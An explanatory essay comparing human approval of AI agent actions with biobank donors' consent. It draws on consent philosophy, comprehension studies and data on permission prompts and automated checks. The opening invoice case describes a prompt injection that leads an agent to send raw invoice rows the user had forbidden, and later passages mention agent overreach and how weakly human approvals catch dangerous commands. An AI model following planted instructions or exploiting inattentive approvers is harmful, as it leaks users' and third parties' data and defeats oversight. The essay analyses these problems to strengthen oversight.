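# Meaningful human approval of AI actions whose consequences the approver cannot foresee

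## What a person's approval of an AI action is meant to do

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. Many agents ask a person for approval, a recorded yes, before taking an action with effects outside the program. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe one such request in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user allows the tool that sends the file, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. If the user approves, the auditor receives the raw invoice rows,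 which the user had ruled out.

Human approval of an AI action has a normative purpose, which is to settle who may do what and who answers for it, and a safety purpose, which is to make harmful actions less likely to go ahead. Approval may not serve either purpose when the approver cannot foresee the action's consequences. Medical research faced this problem earlier, when biobanks began asking donors of blood and tissue to consent to studies that nobody had yet designed.

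### Forms of approval

The invoice case depends on a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny one action before it runs. In an example from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, the prompt shows the description "Run the test suite", the command itself, and a question about whether to proceed. A user can also approve a whole plan. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes a plan mode in which the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit anything until the user accepts the proposal. A standing rule permits a whole class of later actions in advance. For example, choosing "don't ask again" in the test-suite prompt allows every later command of that form in the same code repository. Developers can also use approval as a training signal. People judge the steps a system proposes, and training makes the system more likely to propose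 the kind they approved.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Fifteen had users approve actions during the run, 16 had settings that limit what the agent can reach, and 14 had policy rules written by users. None relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. But some of this review is now shifting from people to models. Claude Code now starts interactive sessions by default in an "auto mode", where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. OpenAI uses a separate agent to grade its coding agent's requests to act outside a restricted environment, based partly on the action's likely impact.

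### Why the consequences go unforeseen

Sometimes nobody can know an action's consequences at the time of approval. The 2026 paper *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent told to book a restaurant. The agent passes the user's address to one provider and the booking fails, so that provider already has the address when the agent turns to a restaurant the user might have preferred. The user could not have learned from a longer explanation beforehand that the first booking would fail, but a limit on what the agent may disclose would have helped.

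In other cases the AI system can predict the consequence and the approver cannot. A current model can usually work out what a long shell command will delete, but many people who must approve the command cannot. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) attributes part of the problem to vocabulary, because users care about spending, publishing, deletion and access to private data, and the technical names of an agent's tools express none of these. A patient facing a doctor is in much the same position. The natural remedy is to disclose the consequence in words the approver understands. However, the explanation may come from the system that the approval is supposed to check, and an agent that has followed planted instructions may describe its own work misleadingly.

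The invoice case has a different cause. Every fact the user needed in order to refuse was on record before the prompt appeared: the original restriction, the selection of the raw rows, and the writing of report.csv. But these facts were spread across earlier steps, and the prompt showed only the last step. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which an action that is permissible on its own completes a workflow that the user forbade. A full log would supply the evidence, but the approver would have to work out which entries bear on the decision.

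### Normative weight and the conditions of valid consent

Philosophers study the normative side of approval as consent. In *Consent*, Dougherty describes permissive consent as releasing people from duties. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich define valid consent as consent that successfully waives a right. A patient who agrees to a blood test waives the right not to have a needle put in their arm, but only for this doctor and this test. Without the waiver, drawing the blood would violate that right.

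The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives three conditions for valid consent: the person must have the capacity to decide, act voluntarily, and have adequate information. Two further requirements, scope and the power to withdraw, determine what the consent covers and how long it lasts.

Capacity is the ability to understand the relevant facts, weigh them against one's values and communicate a choice. Most adult users of an AI agent have it. Capacity is more of a problem in long-running research, where children grow into it and people with cognitive decline may lose it, as Kaye and Prictor point out in *Consent*. Voluntariness excludes coercion, which is roughly a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they agree. Kaye and Prictor also describe a less obvious pressure, where some genetic-testing companies enrol their customers in research through the fine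 print of an online contract.

Unforeseeable consequences make it harder to meet the condition that the approver be informed. Millum and Bromwich start from an experimental vaccine. The trial is run because nobody knows everything about the vaccine, yet people generally think that a volunteer can validly agree to receive it. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the volunteer needs to understand only three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. The third requires both parties to share an understanding of how the consent changes what one may do to the other. For example, if a doctor asks to "draw your blood" and the patient thinks she wants to sketch it, his agreement does not permit her to take blood.

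Other philosophers require more understanding, because they hold that consent must be an autonomous authorization and that a person who fails to grasp the serious risks has not given one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an intermediate position, held by some writers, that consent can be valid if people know their understanding is poor and prefer to go ahead anyway. This position matters for AI because it would let users validly approve an action they don't understand, provided they know they don't understand it. When a prompt looks routine, though, users have little reason to suspect that they are missing anything.

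Whether consent is valid also depends on why the person is ignorant. On the usual view, a patient can validly consent to an untested vaccine whose side effects are unknown simply because the science is at an early stage, but not on the basis of a prognosis given in obscure Latin so that the patient will not understand it. An unreadable shell command is not a deliberate deception, but it is closer to the Latin than to the vaccine because somebody could have explained it. The invoice case also seems to fail Millum and Bromwich's minimal test. The user had asked only for totals, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the file held anything else, so the approval plausibly covered only a file of totals.

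By default, consent covers only a particular act by a particular person. Consent to a blood test does not permit the doctor to hug the patient or a stranger to take the blood. People can also waive only rights that are theirs to waive. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* raises the case of bystanders who are affected by an agent's action without ever having dealt with the agent. The suppliers whose invoice rows reached the auditor are in that position. The user's approval binds them only if a contract or an office gives the user authority over their data. Many approvals of agent actions are therefore more like a sign-off within an organisation than a patient's consent.

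The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks* (2002, revised 2016) gives donors the right to alter their consent, or to have their identifiable data and samples withdrawn, at any time and without reprisal. This right covers only future use. AI agents can fall short even of this. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke a session's access to a folder once it had been granted. Better settings would fix that, but withdrawal could still come too late, because once a message has gone out, the recipient may have stored the data and other agents may have acted on it.

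### Safety weight in numbers

The simplest measure of safety weight is the detection rate, the share of harmful proposals that the approver refuses. This rate is misleading on its own because a person who refuses everything scores 100%. Hossain and colleagues therefore report approval rates for both legitimate and unsafe proposals. The likelihood ratio of an approval is the approval rate for harmful proposals divided by the approval rate for harmless ones. If the ratio is 1, an approval gives no information about whether the action is harmful, while a ratio near 0 makes an approval strong evidence that the action is harmless.

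In an invented example of how the two measures work, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The approver refuses 2 of the harmful ones and approves everything else.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 8 | 990 | 998 |
| Refused | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 2/10, or 20%. The approver says yes to 80% of harmful proposals and 100% of harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that an approved action is harmful:

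posterior odds of harm = prior odds of harm × likelihood ratio

Before approval, the odds that an action is harmful are 10 to 990. The approver stops a fifth of the harmful actions without holding up any useful work, so approval multiplies those odds by 0.8, giving 8 to 990. The probability of harm falls from 1% to about 0.8%, so an approved action is still nearly as likely to be harmful as one that nobody reviewed.

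An approver who decided by flipping a coin would block about 5 of the 10 harmful actions, a detection rate of 50%, along with about 495 harmless ones. This would halve both the harm and the work done, but the approved actions would be as risky as before, and the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1. The detection rate thus measures the share of harmful actions the approval step blocks, while the likelihood ratio measures how much an auditor or a manager can later infer from an approval.

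The risk that remains after approval also depends on the prior odds that a proposal is harmful. If attackers plant instructions that make 100 of the 1,000 proposals harmful, and the approver's ratio is still 0.8, each approved action has about an 8% chance of being harmful.

### One weight without the other

Bioethicists' reasons for requiring consent include protecting people's welfare and respecting their autonomy, which correspond roughly to the two weights. These aims can conflict, as when a Jehovah's Witness with full capacity refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. The refusal does nothing for the patient's health, but it has full normative weight, so doctors must honour it even though the patient may die.

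The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the main danger in studies of anonymized medical records is a security breach, a serious but technical risk that few patients could assess. A patient might understand the study well and agree freely, but this consent would not make them any safer. Protection has to come from the law and from the people who run the computers.

A check can also make actions safer without authorizing them. Suppose a contractor checks a law firm's outgoing files and stops half of those that would leak client secrets. The contractor has no authority over those secrets, so approving a file does not permit the firm to disclose them. Similarly, an automatic reviewer like the one in Claude Code's auto mode may block many harmful actions, but any permission for the actions it lets through must come from the user's original request and choice of mode.

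### Biobanks and their models of consent

A biobank stores human samples and health data for research, much of it not yet planned. Traditionally, participants give informed consent to one study after researchers explain its aims, methods and risks. A biobank cannot explain later studies when it takes a sample, because they do not exist yet. Asking donors again before each study would be burdensome and sometimes impossible, according to *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* (Wiertz and Boldt, 2022). The paper also discusses "consent fatigue", in which people who receive many similar requests stop reading them and agree out of habit. Users of AI agents face the same risk from repeated permission prompts.

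The parallel between biobank donors and users of AI agents has limits. Donors usually can't foresee how their samples will be used because nobody can at the time. An agent's user may also lack foresight because the system can predict more than the user can, or because the evidence is scattered across a log. Biobank research is also slow enough for a committee to examine each study after the donor consents and before the sample is used, whereas an agent may act within a second of approval.

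Bioethicists have proposed several ways for donors to agree:

| Model | What the donor agrees to |
|---|---|
| Specific consent | One described study |
| Broad consent | Future studies of a stated kind, under stated safeguards |
| General or blanket consent | Any future research, without such limits |
| Tiered consent | Only the categories that the donor selects, for example by type of disease |
| Dynamic consent | Choices on an online platform, which informs donors over time and lets them change their minds |
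| Meta consent | Specific or broad consent for each area of research, as the donor prefers |
| Re-consent | A changed use, after the biobank has gone back to the donor |

Wiertz and Boldt find no common standard for where broad consent ends and general consent begins. *Context-Relative Norms Determine the Appropriate Type of Consent in Clinical Biobanks* distinguishes broad from blanket consent by its ethical oversight, in which committees check that later uses stay within the biobank's scope. Bioethicists still dispute whether broad consent is informed enough to count as valid consent, but Kaye and Prictor describe it as an agreement that others will govern the research. On this view, known as consent for governance, the donor agrees to a way of making later decisions, not to the later uses themselves. A user who leaves an agent in auto mode does something comparable, with a classifier in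 place of the ethics committee.

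## How much biobank donors understand of what they sign

A donor who lets others govern the research still agrees that the biobank will take blood, store it for years, read the donor's medical records and pass data to researchers the donor will never meet. If the donor does not understand this, the signature may authorise less than the biobank assumes. Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt, who worked together at Duke University, spent much of the 2010s studying what donors need to understand and how many of them do.

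### What experts said a donor must grasp

Research regulations list what a consent form must disclose but don't specify how much of it a person must understand for the consent to be valid. Beskow, Dombeck and colleagues asked 51 experts that question in *Informed consent for biobanking* (2015). The experts included genome scientists, biobank managers, ethicists and representatives of research participants. The study used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer a series of surveys anonymously and see the group's results from each survey before answering the next.

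The panellists read a model consent form in 16 parts. For each part, they gave the minimum a donor would have to say if asked to explain it. Their instructions stated that a coordinator would go over the topic again with any donor who answered wrongly, and would turn away anyone who still could not explain it.

The first round produced 238 pieces of information. The researchers kept the 84 that at least a fifth of the panel had mentioned, and by the third round they had condensed these into a short statement for each of 16 topics. They had set the threshold for agreement at 70% of panellists beforehand, and 15 of the statements reached it. The exception was the statement on the US law against genetic discrimination: 53% of the panel accepted that donors need to understand nothing about the law, while 60% accepted that donors should know such a law exists. Agreement on the risk of a privacy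 breach only just reached 70%, and most of the dissenters thought donors should have to understand more than the statement required.

The resulting standard is modest. Donors should know, for example, that the biobank will draw their blood, that they should not expect to benefit, and that they can leave but cannot recall samples from studies already under way. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *True/False Comprehension Assessment for Biobanking* reproduces the statements and the quiz the team built from them, which has 21 true-or-false items, such as "Once I sign up, I cannot leave the Biobank", and a second version of each item for retesting.

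### How many people met the standard

*Developing a Simplified Consent Form for Biobanking* (Beskow, Friedman and colleagues, 2010) describes a two-page consent form in plain language. In *Improving biobank consent comprehension*, Beskow, Lin and colleagues (2017) then compared a simplified form with a traditional one in a national online survey. They grouped participants by four levels of education and, within each level, randomly assigned them one of the two forms. Everyone took a quiz on the form, and anyone who missed a question reread the relevant part and answered a second version of the question.

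People who read the simplified form did no worse than the others. The researchers had also expected it to help people with the least education, but it made no significant difference to them. Rereading and retesting raised scores with both forms and at every level of education, though the least educated group still struggled.

*Exploring Understanding of "Understanding"* (Beskow and Weinfurt, 2019) reports that about a third of a sample weighted to represent English-speaking US adults still fell short of the 100% score required by the panel's standard after a retest. *Incorporating Biobank Consent into a Healthcare Setting* (Kasperbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) puts the survey's average score at 83% and the share of perfect scores at 20%, presumably on the first attempt.

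The retest was lenient. People retook only the items they had missed, so their scores could not fall. The two versions of each item in the published quiz also have opposite answers, so someone who ticked "true" every time would miss nine items at first and then get all nine right on the retest. Some people who passed may therefore have understood less than their scores suggest.

Other features of the survey probably made people's understanding look worse than it was. They were not joining a real biobank, so they had little reason to read closely, and a single persistent error was enough to fail. People can also give a wrong answer because they understand a word differently from the researchers. In *Improving Translation and Cultural Appropriateness of Spanish-Language Consent Materials for Biobanks*, a small study of Spanish-language forms, several people lost a mark for expecting a personal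 health benefit. They explained that the biobank might tell them about a serious, treatable condition, which they considered a benefit, so it is hard to say that they had misunderstood.

### What the experts did with the result

In a fourth round, Beskow and Weinfurt showed the panel how many people had failed each quiz item twice, and asked whether a biobank should enrol these people, refuse them, give them further review or do something else. The panel still regarded many of the items as essential, but there was no longer a consensus on others, because more than 30% of respondents would now enrol people who had not understood them.

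The two researchers then interviewed about half the panel. Many interviewees called the survey figures a reality check, and one said, "We all kinda backed down." The original instructions had told them that people who failed would be excluded, but they had not known how many people that would be. One interviewee admitted assuming that everybody would understand such basic points.

More than three-quarters of the interviewees still wanted a minimum standard of understanding, and about two-thirds of those wanted some consequence for failing to meet it. Yet about half of all interviewees would enrol people who fell short, including roughly a third of those who supported a minimum. Several were uncomfortable with their own conclusions. One ethicist found it troubling to care so much about the wording of consent forms and then let people join without understanding them.

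Many of them appealed to the low risk of biobank research, where the main danger after the blood draw is a loss of privacy. Others relied on the ethics committees and oversight boards that review each use of the samples. These safety arguments carry weight, but the protection they describe does not come from the donor's consent. The survey and interviews also did not measure whether donors who understood more were safer.

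Some interviewees appealed to autonomy, which bears on how much moral weight a donor's consent carries. They thought people should decide for themselves how much they need to know. One said that if a person prefers to think about lunch during the explanation, respecting autonomy means letting them. A few also said that if staff spent their time repeating explanations, a biobank might recruit far fewer people and medical research would suffer.

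Others insisted that donors should understand what they were agreeing to. "If we're going to get consent, it ought to mean something," said one ethicist. Another thought that enrolling someone who did not know they could withdraw flagrantly violated the purpose of consent. A participant representative worried that donors who had misunderstood the project would spread their mistakes through their communities.

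Beskow and Weinfurt then changed the example to a large trial of a new cancer drug. If low risk had been the main reason for leniency, many of the lenient interviewees should have changed their views. All of them said that understanding matters more in such a trial, but nearly all kept their earlier views about whether to set a minimum and whether to enforce it. One of the few who changed their views argued that a patient must understand that the drug's toxic effects could kill them. The sample was small, and Beskow and Weinfurt treat the proportions as preliminary. Still, the answers suggest that low risk was only a supporting reason for most of the lenient interviewees, and that they objected to turning away a willing adult.

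### Whether better forms help

Some panellists hoped to avoid the choice because they believed that a patient, skilful explanation would enable almost anyone to meet the standard. Trials of consent forms provide limited support for this belief.

The largest comparison of long and short consent forms was part of START, a trial in people with HIV that compared starting drug treatment at once with waiting. Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, randomly assigned 154 clinics to use a form of 5,927 words or one of 1,821. Right after signing, 4,229 people answered questions, and the median score was 13 out of 16 with either form. Of those given the long form, 82% knew that who started treatment early would be decided at random, compared with 80% of those given the short one. The form may have mattered little because staff also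 talked to the patients, usually for an hour or more at nearly half the clinics. The short form was also only about one school grade easier to read.

In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) asked 334 US adults to imagine joining a trial of a stroke-prevention drug. Each person read one of three consent forms online, with no conversation about it, and then answered 14 questions without being able to look back at the form.

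| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Could name the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The medium form clearly did best. The short form also used plain words and tables, so its lower score suggests it left out detail readers needed.

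Some of Beskow and Weinfurt's interviewees proposed skipping the quiz and accepting a donor's own statement of having understood. The last two rows of the table are relevant to this proposal. Almost everyone in the 2026 trial would have passed that test, but at least six in ten readers of the long form must have felt well informed while being unable to name the drug's most common risk.

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) is an older review that covers a wider range of methods, with 54 interventions from randomised trials. It pooled the trials where possible and expressed the effects in standard deviations so that results from different quizzes could be compared. Improved forms raised understanding by 1.73 standard deviations and longer discussions by 0.53, while video and computer presentations had no clear effect. The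 effect for improved forms is very large, which is surprising given the review's finding that only 41% of them produced a significant gain.

The numbers are small, but the individual trials suggest that a form that does well in an online test may not help much in a clinic. Of the 15 improved forms tested on people imagining a study, eight raised scores significantly. Of the seven tested on people facing a real decision, only one did, and its main change was to ask people to opt out of the study instead of opting in. START and the 2026 trial fit the same pattern, with no gain among real patients and a clear gain among people imagining a trial. Talking with people may work better than editing the form. Two of the four longer discussions tested in real studies improved understanding, and in one of them a telephone call from a cancer nurse raised the average score from 66% to 83%.

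Kasperbauer and colleagues tested donors' understanding in a working biobank, where recruiters approached patients who were waiting for a doctor or a blood test. The team had cut the consent form from more than 2,600 words to about 1,200 and added an illustration of how donation works. They then asked new donors 11 questions from the Beskow quiz, chosen because an expert panel considered the topics essential. The first 114 donors answered 53% of the questions correctly. The researchers added six bullet points to the end of the form, restating what people had most often missed, and tested another 144 donors, who also answered 53% correctly. Nobody in either group got every question right, so none of the 258 donors had shown adequate understanding by the panel's original standard.

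That verdict is too harsh in one respect, because most of the donors answered several days after signing, and some had probably forgotten points they had understood when they signed.

### What donors remember later

Surveys of existing donors mostly measure this kind of recall. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* (D'Abramo, Schildmann and Vollmann, 2015) reviewed ten studies of people who had gone through a biobank's consent procedure. Of the 930 donors who answered a questionnaire in a 2005 Swedish study by Hoeyer and colleagues, only 64.5% knew they had agreed to give a blood sample, and only 31.6% believed they could withdraw their consent. Among 229 people in US genome studies, more than a quarter did not remember signing a consent document, and 54% could not correctly say with whom they had agreed to share their genetic data. The participants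 nevertheless felt they had understood enough to decide.

Results were much better in an Italian study that gave 430 cancer patients information from several sources and then tested them. More than 95% of the answers were correct, although only 36.5% of the patients had known beforehand what a biobank was. The Swedish and Italian studies questioned people at different points, so the contrast does not show that the Italian patients would remember more years later.

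Forgetting does not cancel a consent that was valid when the donor gave it. A patient who understood an operation and agreed to it has authorised the surgeon, even if the patient forgets the details by the next morning. One of Beskow and Weinfurt's interviewees made the same point about biobanks: "If they forget it five minutes later, fine." We therefore cannot infer from the Swedish figures how many of the original consents were valid.

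A biobank may keep a sample for decades, and the right to withdraw is the donor's main remaining control over it. Donors who do not know they have this right are unlikely to use it, so their staying is poor evidence that they still agree.

It also matters whether better-informed donors would have decided differently. In the 2017 survey, people with higher quiz scores were more willing to join, so there was no sign that ignorance was inflating enrolment, though people who find research appealing may read more carefully. D'Abramo and colleagues also describe a US study in which participants did change their decisions after learning more. Participants in genome research first decided whether to allow public release of their data, using forms that offered different numbers of options. At a later visit, the researchers explained all the options, including release only to approved users, and agreement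 to public release fell from 83.9% to 53.1%. Many participants had originally agreed to public release without knowing that a more restricted option was available.

### Whether valid consent requires comprehension

Beskow and Weinfurt conclude that understanding may be better seen as an ethical aspiration than as a requirement. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan defended that position in *The Lancet* in 2003. On this view, researchers must disclose the relevant facts and try to make them clear, but a person who fails to grasp them can still give valid consent. Danielle Bromwich published a reply in 2015. The question remains open, and *Exploring Understanding of "Understanding"* drew 13 published responses, with titles ranging from "Ignorance Isn't Bliss" to "The Unbearable Requirement of Informed Consent".

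The survey results suggest an argument for the aspiration view. If valid consent requires people to understand everything on the panel's list, biobanks should turn away about a third of willing adults. That seems wrong to many people, including many of the experts who wrote the list. On this argument, then, valid consent cannot require understanding the whole list.

The argument leaves out the possibility that it is acceptable to enrol someone without valid consent if the research is valuable and very unlikely to hurt them. Some biobanks have operated without anything like informed consent. Kasperbauer and colleagues mention BioVU, Vanderbilt's biobank, which included patients unless they opted out. After three years, most patients did not know it existed. Low risk and good oversight may have justified including them, but their agreement cannot have. The panel's fourth-round answers are ambiguous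 because a panellist who would enrol a donor who does not understand what they are signing may think the consent is valid, or may think validity matters little when the stakes are so low.

Researchers can control what they disclose and how clearly they write it, but they cannot guarantee that a donor understands, so it seems unfair to hold them to that result. This is a good reason not to blame a careful researcher, but it does not show that the donor has agreed. If a patient at a blood test believes that the extra vial is for her own diagnosis, she has not given it to research, however clear the form was. The researcher has made an honest mistake about what she permitted.

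The appeal to autonomy is stronger, but it covers only people who knowingly decline the details. The 2026 trial points to a different, larger group, who wrongly believe they are well informed and so have not chosen to do without the information.

Millum and Bromwich take a middle position by separating what researchers must disclose from what donors must understand. Researchers must disclose a good deal, because someone who hides or obscures relevant facts gains improper control over another person's decision. The donor has to meet only their three minimal conditions, and the hardest for a biobank donor is knowing what the permission allows. A researcher may therefore sometimes enrol a willing person who has not understood part of what the researcher had to tell her.

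This gives a way to sort the quiz items, which all count equally under the 100% pass mark. A donor can misunderstand who profits from new products, or which law forbids discrimination, and still know what she is letting the biobank do. She does need to know that it will take her blood for research, read her medical records and share her data, because this is what she is permitting. The right to withdraw is a less obvious case. A donor who wrongly thinks her consent is permanent believes she is giving away more than she is, so her error need not invalidate her consent, though it may stop her from withdrawing it.

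Sorted this way, the evidence is less damning than the headline figures, but it still does not show that donors validly consented to everything they signed. Kasperbauer and colleagues found that donors did particularly badly on the questions about medical records and data sharing, both of which donors permit by signing. Many donors may have validly consented to giving blood but not to opening their records, and a single signature at the end of the form does not distinguish the two. A biobank could check donors' understanding of each permission separately and leave the records closed if a donor had not realised that the biobank would read them.

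The minimal view is harder to accept for the cancer trial. A patient might know that she is agreeing to take an experimental drug but fail to grasp that it could kill her, even though her doctor told her clearly. Her consent appears to meet Millum and Bromwich's three conditions. Philosophers who require a grasp of serious risks would still call it invalid, and the interviewee who changed sides over this trial evidently felt the same. The two sides disagree about whether a serious risk is part of what the patient permits or only background to her decision. This matters little when someone gives a blood sample to a well-run biobank, but when the drug is toxic, the case for requiring the patient to understand the risk seems to me much stronger than the case for enrolling her without that understanding.

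A user who approves a shell command without knowing that it deletes a folder does not know what the command itself does, so the approval, like the one in the invoice case, may fail even the minimal test.

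## Approving commands one at a time in Claude Code

A biobank donor usually signs once, but a developer who reviews an AI agent's commands by hand may answer dozens or hundreds of requests in a day, often in the middle of other work. A Claude Code session begins when the developer opens the program in a project folder and describes a task, such as fixing a failing test. The model chooses an action, the software around it carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with hundreds of these rounds.

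In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, but it reads files in the project folder without asking. A shell command is a line of text that the operating system carries out with the user's privileges, so it can list the contents of a folder or erase the folder.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment measuring how often people refuse a dangerous command that appears among ordinary ones. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt,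 and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a detection rate of 13.6%. The automated check behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

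| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

There is little sign here that a person would catch much of what the automated check misses. Testers refused about 5% of the commands that the check let through, and adding their refusals to the check's would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

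Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. One would expect this decline from approval fatigue, the counterpart of consent fatigue in medical research. But fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Some may not have been reading from the start, and others may have read the command without recognising the danger. Part of the decline could also have occurred because the testers who clicked fastest were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

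The artificial setting probably affected the results in both directions. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting months of work, but people who know they are being evaluated often try harder. The experiment also covered only plainly dangerous commands. Many harmful commands look ordinary and do damage only because of where the user runs them, and people would presumably catch fewer of those.

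Anthropic was testing its own product, and the article that reported the results also announced that auto mode would become the default, which is a reason to want an independent replication. Still, the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if the results were quite biased. If developers working on their own projects refused three times as often as the testers, they would stop about 41% of the dangerous commands, less than half the share the check stopped.

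### How much an approval tells an auditor

The likelihood ratio of these approvals also depends on how often people approve harmless commands. In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and since nearly all prompts are presumably harmless, this is a reasonable stand-in. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so:

likelihood ratio = 0.864 / 0.97 ≈ 0.89

In the invented example earlier, where 10 of 1,000 commands are harmful, knowing that a user approved a command would lower the probability that it is harmful from 1% to roughly 0.9%. An auditor therefore learns almost nothing from the approval about whether the command was safe.

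The two rates come from different groups, the first from testers in an artificial environment and the second from customers at work. The right denominator would be the testers' own approval rate for harmless commands, which Anthropic does not give, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. The ratio would be 0.86 if the testers approved every harmless command and 0.96 if they approved only 90% of them. With the customers' 97% rate as the denominator, the ratio rises from about 0.86 early in a session to 0.98 after 50 prompts.

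A similar rough calculation is possible for the automated check, which let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier evaluation in which the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff. Together these figures give a ratio of about 0.11, which would lower the probability of harm from 1% to about 0.1%. The earlier evaluation also included 52 real cases of overreach, where the agent had gone beyond what an employee asked for. The check missed 17% of these, which gives a worse ratio of 0.17, though from a very small sample.

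### Why a high rejection rate proves little

An approval rate of 97% is not by itself evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 3% were harmful. Anthropic takes the figure to suggest that many users approve commands by reflex, but the tester study is much better evidence for that. In March 2026, the company put the approval rate at 93%. The rise since then could mean that users became less attentive or that the agent proposed fewer bad commands.

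The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently engage with plans more than with commands. Whether reviewing plans is safer depends on the detection rate, which is the share of harmful plans that users reject. The 39% figure covers all plans, so it doesn't tell us that share. If 20 of 1,000 plans are harmful and users reject 390, those 390 could include all 20 harmful plans or none of them. If users reject plans for reasons unrelated to harm, they will stop about 39% of the harmful ones by chance, just as the coin-flipping approver stopped half.

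Many rejections probably have nothing to do with danger. The option to refuse a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell Claude what to change, so people will choose it when they want a different design or remember something they forgot to mention. A survey of developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) supports this. Asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% of respondents said that it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

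Plan review may still prevent some harm. A plan describes the whole job in prose, so a user can notice that the agent intends to delete the old database it was asked to copy. Whether users do notice is unknown, because Anthropic has published no test in which testers received a harmful plan. This matters more now that the first option for accepting a plan also starts auto mode, since the plan may be the last thing the user approves in that session.

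### How developers say they approve

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not significantly less likely to approve its actions without close review. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers can read finished code at leisure and return to it later, but when an approval prompt interrupts their work, they have to predict the effects of an action that has not happened yet and may leave no trace in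 the code. However, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code approved four of the seven types of action more carefully, including destructive commands.

Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or disrupt operations, also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven types. The survey cannot show that awareness makes people careless, because it took place at one point in time and other differences between the groups could explain the results. But it suggests that warning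 developers about incidents is unlikely to be enough.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of their habits. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking alike.

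These answers are more reassuring than the tester study. In the same survey, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, a habit that should have caught a plainly dangerous command. The respondents were not the people Anthropic tested, and some may be as careful as they claim. But people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, and a person who clicks through a prompt without reading it has no reason to remember it. Both surveys also relied on volunteers, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other doubtful responses.

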